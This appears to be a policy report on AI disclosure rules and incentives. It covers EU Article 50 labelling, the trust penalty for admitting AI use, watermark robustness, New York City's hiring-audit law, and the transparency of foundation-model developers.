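Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use those systems in their work. The table is based on the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Let people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
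| Provider | Mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployer | Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by physical traits | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer | Visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 |

Only the marking requirement for older systems was postponed, and that four-month delay ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so the whole article now applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national market surveillance authorities handle most of the enforcement.

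A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The duty to label deepfakes has a large gap because it falls only on deployers, and someone who makes a deepfake for private reasons and posts it on social media is not a deployer. The duty to label text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility.

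The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, explains how to comply. Under the code, providers put two marks on most content: a digitally signed record in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) needs no mark. Providers must also offer a free tool for detecting their marks. Deployers can use a standard EU icon that reads "AI generated" or "AI modified".

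The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November, 103 of them for the section on marking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 103, but xAI, Amazon and Midjourney were not. Signing is weak evidence that a company is trustworthy, because the code adds no duties to those in the Act and signatories can expect fewer requests for information from regulators.

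### The penalty for admitting it

The best-known evidence on how people react to such admissions comes from two researchers at the University of Arizona. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, summarise 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives the size of the loss in three of the settings:

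- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. Participants who used AI a lot themselves reacted the same way, though a positive view of technology softened the effect slightly. Schilke and Reimann argue that trust falls because people expect human effort in writing and creative work, and see the work as less legitimate when AI does it.

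Trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector. Neither summary includes a figure for this loss.

Later studies suggest that the penalty depends on the setting and on what the disclosure contains. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed version, but readers checked sources more often with either disclosure. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the one-line version.

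In research writing, disclosure may even help. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers speculated about who or what had written abstracts that lacked a disclosure. Disclosure ended this speculation and increased trust. Abstracts written by a person and edited by AI were rated clearest, while fully AI-written ones scored lowest on quality and trust.

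Results from advertising are mixed too. MediaCat UK reports research in which disclosing AI use cut the share of people who clicked on an ad by 2.23 percentage points. The drop was larger for handmade products and smaller where the ad stressed the efficiency of machines. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites another advertising study that found both positive and negative effects, and notes that the experiments it reviews used only American, Dutch and British participants. A penalty of up to a fifth is therefore a reasonable estimate for creative and professional work, but it varies and may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary.

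### How likely exposure must be

The separation condition from the start of the report needs a small change here because the honest person is also penalized. Let D be the loss from disclosing, E the loss from being exposed, and q the chance of exposure. A person who has used AI does better by disclosing only if D < q × E, or equivalently q > D/E.

Take the graphic designer, for whom D is 20%. Since the size of E is unknown, the table tries several values.

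| Loss of trust if exposed | Chance of exposure needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 25% |

Suppose the designer earns €50,000 a year and income falls by the same percentage as trust. Disclosing AI use lowers trust by 20% and costs €10,000, while being exposed lowers it by 30% and costs €15,000. If the chance of exposure is 10%, hiding AI use costs €1,500 on average, which is €8,500 less than disclosing it. A fine for hiding it would have to exceed €85,000, bringing the total cost of exposure above €100,000, before disclosure became the cheaper choice.

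Article 50 allows fines far above that, but it doesn't cover a professor's grades, an applicant's cover letter or much of a designer's work. Large fines also make false accusations expensive. If a detector wrongly accused 2% of the designers who had never used AI, every designer who had never used it would face an expected loss of €2,000.

These figures assume that clients take silence to mean a designer didn't use AI. If clients were suspicious of silence, disclosure would be more attractive. Suppose 80% of designers use AI, and clients' trust is 100 for a designer who used no AI, 80 for one who disclosed it and 70 for one who was exposed. If all the AI users hide it and clients know this, clients will trust silent designers less. At a 36% chance of exposure, a silent designer who hasn't been caught has a trust score of about 86, and hiding AI use yields an average of 80, the same as disclosing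 it. Above 36%, some designers start to disclose.

But the designers who stay silent are then more likely not to have used AI, so clients trust silence more and hiding AI use becomes attractive again. For every designer to disclose, the chance of exposure still has to reach 67%.

### What a missing label suggests

Psychologists have found a similar problem with warnings on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues showed about 5,000 people true and false headlines. Some participants saw no warnings, while others saw warnings on some of the false headlines. The warnings made the marked headlines slightly less believable, but they also made the unmarked ones more believable, including the false ones. People seem to have assumed that somebody had checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong.

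The same inference is reasonable for AI labels, which is why it is hard to train people out of it. If half of 100 realistic videos are AI-made and none are labelled, a viewer should give each a 50% chance of being AI-made. If 60% of the AI-made videos carry labels, 20 of the 70 unlabelled videos are AI-made, so the chance for an unlabelled video falls to 29%. If 90% carry labels, it falls to 9%. Better labelling therefore leaves fewer AI-made videos unlabelled, but makes each of those more convincing. The people who make them are also likely to be those with the most to gain from deceiving viewers, because an honest studio has little reason to break the law.

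Pennycook and colleagues tested warnings about accuracy, not AI labels, so the size of the effect could differ. Readers who don't expect labels to be reliable may react in the opposite way. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reader reviews on Amazon, points out that readers can suspect any book of being AI-generated when nobody can verify where it came from. That suspicion harms authors who wrote every word themselves.

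In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some of the true headlines as verified. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, since readers could tell that a headline with no mark had not been checked. The equivalent for AI would be to let honest photographers and publishers prove that their material is authentic, so that readers have a reason to be wary of anything without proof.

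### Whether marks survive

Machine-readable marks could solve much of the problem, because the provider's software adds them whether or not the user is honest. The signed metadata can also record where authentic material came from. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, only C2PA fits the code's description of signed metadata. C2PA is an open standard that attaches a tamper-evident history to a file, and some cameras can attach one when they take a picture.

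Metadata is easy to lose because a screenshot doesn't copy it. A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content, in the pixels of an image or the choice of words in a text. The code lists what marks should withstand, including compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and paraphrasing, but it sets no minimum survival rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company tests its marks against its own standards. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, had asked for stronger rules on public reporting. The final version requires companies to give regulators their compliance documents on request.

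There is therefore little public evidence on whether marks survive on platforms, and most of it predates the new rules. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial, in a description they had to open. At about the same time, the publication Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on several large platforms, and about 30% received a correct label. Both tests measured what viewers were told, so some marks may have survived without the platform displaying them. The code only "encourages" platforms to preserve metadata.

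Deliberate removal is a greater threat to watermarks than ordinary reposting. In a 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked images and had a generative model rebuild them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by one well-known method, while simpler attacks removed at most 3%. Newer watermarks may hold up better, but users can avoid them by running an openly downloadable model with the watermark switched off. Attackers can also discredit a real photograph by copying a watermark onto it.

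Someone also has to look for the mark. If it survives 80% of the time but only one client in ten checks, the graphic designer's chance of exposure is 8%, far below the 67% needed. Checking is laborious now because fact-checkers have to try each company's detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Having platforms check every upload automatically would help much more than asking individual readers to check.

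Labels will probably remain weakest for text. Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their writing. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the mark indicates how likely it is that Claude was involved. The mark can't be traced to a person or a conversation. Because text watermarks are less reliable, the code lets companies restrict detectors for them to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators. This protects honest writers from false accusations by amateurs, but it means that most clients can't check text for a watermark.

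### Method and reliability

Even perfect marks would show only how content was made. The code states that visible labels are meant to inform people about artificial origin, not about whether the content is trustworthy. But readers use the labels to judge both. Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or humans had written them, partly because they assumed that AI had done all the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which participants preferred AI-written answers until they learned that AI had written them.

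An AI label can identify people who use AI, but it gives the public very little information about which of them are careful. A charity that uses an AI voice to read accurate medical advice may need the same icon as a company selling a fake cure. The "generated" and "modified" versions of the icon add a little detail about the method, but a single change to a video labelled "modified" can reverse its meaning.

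The exemption for reviewed text comes closer to a test of reliability, since it requires a person to examine the substance and somebody to take responsibility for publishing it. The Commission doesn't count superficial checks, such as correcting spelling, as review. But publishers that sign the code don't have to document the review of individual articles, so a careless website can claim the exemption by naming an editor and writing a policy. An article without a label may be the work of a journalist, an AI draft that an editor checked line by line, or an AI draft that nobody read.

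## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants before a person reads their applications. Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City who do this to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so it is hard to tell whether an employer that publishes no audit is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

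### What employers must publish

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines "substantially" in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law applies if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

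The law applies to an employer that gives 40% of the weight to a software score and 30% each to an interview and a written test. If the employer lowered the score's weight to 30% and raised the other two to 35% each, the law would no longer apply, although the software would be the same and a low score could still keep someone from being hired.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of applicants that the software moves forward, called the selection rate, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio, which the employer must publish on its website. The table shows some figures from the department's worked example.

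| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.4 as long as it publishes the figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Ratios for small groups are unstable. If the software had selected eight of the 17 Native American women instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided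 they report the group's size and selection rate.

If the software gives applicants scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore publish a perfect ratio for men and women even if everyone in that top 5% was a man.

Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and list the qualifications it will assess. The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. A general notice on the employer's website is enough.

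The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### Searching for the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could differ for shops or warehouses.

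The students may have missed some documents. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. They found audits in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. None of the audits explained the figures well enough for an ordinary applicant to act on them. An applicant would also need to know how biased the employer's human recruiters were, and no law requires employers to publish that.

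A longer search found more audits, but still for only a small share of large companies. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, over 98% of these companies use software to manage applications, but much of it may fall outside the law.

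### What a missing audit can mean

An employer with no published audit may be obeying the law, because it uses no scoring software or gives the scores little weight. It may also be unaware of the law, have misread it, or still be looking for an auditor. Or it may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they don't know which employers the law covers.

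The researchers also had Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some of these were probably right. Lawyers quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* took the same position, saying that their clients used AI to handle large numbers of applications but that people still made the decisions. One lawyer said that several clients had put audits aside after the final rule clarified how much weight a tool needed to have in a decision for the law to apply.

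People outside the company cannot easily check such a claim, because it concerns how recruiters weigh a score. Two employers can use identical software and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies. One employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

The law may still have changed what some employers do. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. If others did the same, fewer applicants would face biased software, but the public would see only that these employers had published no audit.

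### Why the published results look good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. A single report can contain dozens of ratios, so the share of tools with at least one low ratio could be much higher than 2%. But auditors interviewed for a related study by Groves and colleagues said that, in their experience, many of the tools on sale, and perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Another employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the Cornell students began their search.

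Employers with poor results have reason to keep them private. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue, and the law doesn't protect employers from such suits. Suppose publishing adds a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $1 million. The expected loss is then $50,000. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a full year of violations at $547,500. Even if the city always imposed the maximum, hiding the result would be cheaper unless the chance of a fine was above about 9%. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 has much less to fear from publishing.

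This sorts employers by their results, but outsiders can barely see the sorting. Suppose that out of 1,000 employers, 600 use no covered tool, 200 have good results and 200 have poor ones. Suppose also that half of those with good results publish them, and none of those with poor results do. Then 900 employers publish nothing, and 200 of them have poor results. Learning that an employer has published nothing therefore raises the chance that it has poor results only from 20% to 22%.

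Shared audits could also explain the good figures, alongside selective publication. Employers that use the same vendor's software can share one audit if each contributes its data, and the combined result can hide a problem at one of them. For example, suppose ten employers each receive 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women. Nine select half of each group, while the tenth selects half the men and a quarter of the women. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.5, but all ten can publish a combined ratio of 0.95.

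Missing data can also hide violations of the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could be violating it once applicants of unknown race or sex are taken into account. The department's worked example has 250 such applicants. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the software rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to just under the rule's threshold of 0.80.

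### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller's staff called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they examined the same companies.

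These 17 possible violations concern basic requirements such as the auditor's independence, the data used and where the company posted the results. The department had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. As Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department took the 32 companies from lists of employers that researchers already knew had published audits. So it checked employers that had accepted that the law applied to them, while an employer that hadn't published an audit faced little risk of being checked unless somebody complained.

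Complaints were unlikely to expose many silent employers. Applicants often can't tell whether software ranked them, and the city's complaints system worked badly. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The point about resources is reasonable, but the lack of evidence means little because the department had hardly looked at employers that published nothing. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, monitor whether audits are up to date, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. It declined to set up a process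 for finding violations without a complaint, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

The department has since become more aggressive generally. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. Algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. In an autumn 2026 speech, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

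More staff will help little if the department keeps checking only employers that publish audits. Wright and colleagues believed the law gave the department no power to start its own investigations, but the comptroller's staff concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the department could ask employers that don't publish audits what software they use.

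### Making silence informative

Unravelling cannot begin while employers with nothing to disclose look the same as employers hiding a bad result. The simplest remedy would be to require every employer above a certain size either to publish an audit or to state that it uses no covered tool. In the example of 1,000 employers, 600 would truthfully state that they use none. If the others behaved as before, only 300 would remain silent, and 200 of those would have poor results. The chance that a silent employer had a poor result would therefore rise from 22% to 67%. All 300 would also be breaking the law, so the city would know which employers to investigate first.

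Employers with poor results could falsely state that they had no covered tool, so the form should ask for facts instead of a legal opinion: which products score or rank applicants, who makes them, and how recruiters use the scores. An investigator could compare the answers with the employer's software contracts and interview its recruiters. Some employers already post statements of this kind voluntarily, but a few say only that they don't rely "solely" on software, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law.

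Wright and colleagues would have the rule cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result. This would remove most of the employer's discretion and give employers with the same software the same duties. But an employer that barely looks at the scores would also have to pay for an audit, and would lose one reason to rely on the software less.

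A public register would make audits and statements much easier to find. Gerchick and colleagues recommend one, along with a standard format and a requirement to preserve old audits. They found that employers and auditors had posted new audits at the same web addresses as old ones, which erased the record of earlier results.

Employers with poor results would still fear lawsuits. The city or state could promise not to use a published audit against an employer, but rejected applicants might then lose evidence of discrimination. A narrower promise could protect only employers that fix the problem and publish a better result within a set period. It would not bind federal regulators, so some legal risk would remain.

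Businesses would probably object to another form. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, already describes state and local rules on AI in employment as increasingly complex, citing New York City's law and new notice requirements in Illinois. Adding the question to a report that employers have to file anyway could limit the burden. A bill before New York's governor in 2026 would create such a report, requiring private employers to describe how AI is affecting their workforce and business practices, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

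## What AI developers disclose when no law requires it

In 2025 AI companies were still largely free to say nothing about how they built, tested and protected their models. Some laws now require more disclosure, including California's rule on safety frameworks, but that period allows a fair test of the unravelling argument. If it holds, good developers should have published their practices anyway. Silence should also have been easier to interpret than it is among New York employers, because everyone knows that OpenAI and Google train large models, while some employers have no software to audit.

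### Experiments with silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with a game. One player, the sender, sees a secret number and chooses whether to show it to another player, the receiver, who then guesses it. The sender cannot lie. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is to the number, and senders earn more the higher the guess. If unravelling worked, every sender whose number was above the lowest possible would reveal it.

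In practice, senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers were too trusting when a sender disclosed nothing. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and their predictions closely matched how much they hid.

Receivers can keep overestimating the numbers that senders hide. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 10 and receivers guess 4 whenever they see nothing. Senders with a 1, 2 or 3 gain by staying silent, and senders with a 5 or more gain by disclosing. The hidden numbers then average 2, but receivers who never learn them have no reason to lower their guess. When Jin and colleagues told players the true number after every round, behaviour moved towards full disclosure. The public seldom gets such feedback about AI, so someone who assumes that a silent developer tested its model carefully will usually never find out whether it did.

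### Experiments with long reports

A law can require disclosure, but requiring clear disclosure is harder. For *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), the same economists ran a game in which senders had to report a secret number truthfully but could choose how clearly to report it. In the main sessions, 294 people played 30 rounds each. The secret number was between 1 and 10, and the sender chose a report length from 1 to 20. A computer then produced that many whole numbers, some of them negative, which added up to the secret number. A sender with a 7 could show just the 7 or a table of 20 numbers that summed to 7. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number.

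Over 72% of senders with a secret number of 1 or 2 used at least 15 numbers in their reports, while over 72% of those with a 9 or 10 used five or fewer. Unravelling predicts that nobody with more than a 1 would choose a long report. The long reports misled receivers, who on average guessed 1.2 too high when the secret number was 1 and only 0.4 too low when it was 10.

Receivers knew that long reports usually meant bad news, but they still trusted these reports too much during the game. Their guesses about the numbers behind reports of 16 or more averaged 4.2, while the true average was 3.6. When the researchers asked them afterwards, they were too suspicious of long reports in general, estimating that the same numbers averaged 2.5.

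Jin and colleagues blamed overconfidence. They gave 160 of the players a paid test of four sums like those in the longest reports. About 42% thought they had got all four right, and 34% had. People who overrate their arithmetic rely too much on their own answer and give too little weight to the sender's choice to make the total hard to find. The published version of *Complex Disclosure* is more cautious and allows that receivers may instead have been naive about why senders use long reports.

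Feedback improved receivers' guesses about long reports less than it had improved their guesses about silence. Receivers learned the true number after every round, but over the 30 rounds their guesses fell by only about 0.45, roughly half the average overestimate. A developer that has to publish its test results could probably hide a bad result in a long technical report for years.

Requiring plain statements can discourage disclosure. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) found that senders profited from vague messages by fooling less sophisticated receivers. When the rules allowed only precise messages, receivers found them easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed anything.

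### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic evidence on real developers comes from an index that academic researchers began publishing in 2023. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it afterwards.

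Stanford CRFM asked 23 companies to report on themselves for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Seven (30%) agreed, down from 74% of companies in 2024. The researchers compiled reports on another six from public sources. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

The table gives each company's total and its points on the ten indicators about risks and safeguards.

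| Company | Main customers | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Risks and safeguards (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 95 | +31 | 9 |
| Writer | Businesses | 72 | +16 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Both | 46 | −5 | 7 |
| Google | Both | 41 | −6 | 3 |
| Amazon | Businesses | 39 | −2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Both | 35 | −14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Both | 32 | Not scored in 2024 | 2 |
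| Meta | Consumers | 31 | −29 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Both | 26 | Not scored in 2024 | 0 |
| Mistral | Both | 18 | −37 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | 0 |
| xAI | Both | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | 0 |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, mostly because the set of companies scored changed. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset much of the decline at the others.

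The questions also changed, with only nine indicators staying the same, 36 adapted from old ones and 55 new. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Mistral and Anthropic also wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to write them in 2025. So Meta's fall from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18 are poor measures of how much more secretive each became. But IBM faced the same harder questions and rose from 64 to 95, so the companies' relative positions did change.

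Some developers withheld information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, although its report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of harmful request it considered.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Its scores cover the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, so they are a poor guide to what any one company discloses now.

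### What a low score can mean

Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers, and 23 for the two that Wan and colleagues classed as consumer companies. Their explanation is that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data and safety tests. Consumers have less use for these details.

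With so few companies, other factors could explain part of the gap. All four business sellers wrote their own reports, which let them add information that outsiders could not have found. But among the seven companies that wrote their own, the business sellers still averaged 68 and the other three averaged 36. Amazon also sells to businesses, and it scored about the same as Google.

The high scorers may also have less valuable secrets. IBM reported a total cost of $10 million for one of its Granite models, and Writer reported $7–8 million for its own. A developer that spends far more has more to lose by telling competitors how it built its model. Google gave this as a reason for withholding its computing figures, and Wan and colleagues note that developers disclosed least about the models thought to have used the most computing power. If companies with little to protect lose the least by being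 open, a high score is better evidence of how little a company's secrets are worth than of how far customers can trust it.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much a company prioritises transparency, and less on incentives across the industry. IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, so full disclosure was possible for at least one company. But IBM and Midjourney sell different products to different customers, so the gap between them could reflect different incentives as well as different priorities.

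Five of the largest developers, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies in this group want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. OpenAI scored 35 while it was the world's most valuable private company, so customers and investors do not seem to have punished it much for what it withheld.

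Outsiders may have been right not to assume the worst when developers kept quiet about their training data. Many developers were facing copyright lawsuits, and a careful company could keep quiet for that reason alone. Unravelling, in which developers disclose because silence would be taken as bad news, requires that disclosure not harm the developer. Here, it could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a technical lead.

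### Openness as evidence of safety

There is still a reasonable case for trusting developers that disclose more. Researchers can check a specific statement and customers can complain if it is false, so a careless company risks more by making one. A company that has never tested its model for dangerous capabilities also can't publish test results without inventing them.

These arguments apply mainly to disclosures about risk, which make up a small part of the index. Writer's total was twice OpenAI's, but OpenAI earned seven of the ten points for risks and safeguards and Writer earned four. A company can publish its electricity use, data sources and organisation chart and still release a model it has barely tested. For a customer worried about safety, those ten indicators are therefore a better guide than the total.

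Even these indicators measure only whether a company disclosed something. A developer earns the point for publishing its risk tests, whether the results were reassuring or alarming. The researchers judge whether a disclosure answers the question, but they can't inspect the company's systems to check that the disclosure is true. IBM was the only company to release the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its risk tests.

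Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI both tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. A company can use impressive test results to sell its model, but publishing risks can expose it to lawsuits. The other nine may have run no risk tests, disliked the results or followed their lawyers' advice, and readers can't tell which.

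Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection when they report risks. Companies would then have one less innocent reason to stay silent, so those that still did would look more suspicious. As with New York's hiring audits, the protection would have to be narrow.

### The White House commitments of 2023

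In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and to protect the models' weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Other companies joined later, bringing the total to 16.

Wan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which another team looked for public evidence that the 16 companies that signed the commitments had kept them. The evidence was weakest for the promise to protect model weights, about which 11 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024. Those companies may have protected their weights without saying so, but outsiders could not tell them apart from companies that had done nothing. Because the commitments carried no penalty, signing them revealed little about whether a company would keep its word.

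Wan and colleagues think a general description of a company's security carries little risk, though a company might argue that it would help thieves. They point out that Anthropic and Google both gave one, even though they cited security or secrecy when declining to answer other questions. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described how they protected their weights, some of them for the first time. The two studies covered different companies, so the figures don't measure progress, but a specific question from an outsider drew out answers that the original promise had not. The descriptions may not be accurate.

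President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required some developers to report on their safety measures, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026 the White House returned to voluntary commitments, this time with outside auditors.

### Signals between rival developers

Safety claims matter to other developers as well as to the public, because a developer that thinks its competitors are cutting corners will be tempted to do the same. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the 2024 US election, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that this makes credible signals of benignness urgent. By "benign" he means that a developer poses no significant danger to others, and that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. He thought the 2023 commitments could be seen as an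 attempt to communicate benignness, but that they had not made it credible.

The evidence a rival would need to check a developer's claim may also reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. Brundage is encouraged by arms control, where countries found ways to let each other inspect their nuclear sites without revealing everything. He suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without publishing the evidence, that laws could make all companies disclose the same facts so that none suffers by going first, and that rivals could exchange information a little at a time.

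Brundage proposes a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, for example by revealing that a company shows auditors a different model from the one it uses. Employees often know things that auditors can't see, so rewards could raise the chance of detection enough to deter some false claims. He acknowledges that a badly designed scheme could tempt people to leak secrets or stage the misconduct they report.

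A developer may want to warn its rivals of a danger as well as claim that it is safe itself. The rivals have reason to doubt the warning, because the developer gains ground if they slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyses two competing laboratories that each have private evidence about a coming risk. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence. In the model, fear of losing the race makes both wait for stronger evidence than they should, so even a compelling warning may not lead them to act together. If a laboratory shares evidence selectively to make the danger look worse, its rival also trusts shared evidence less.

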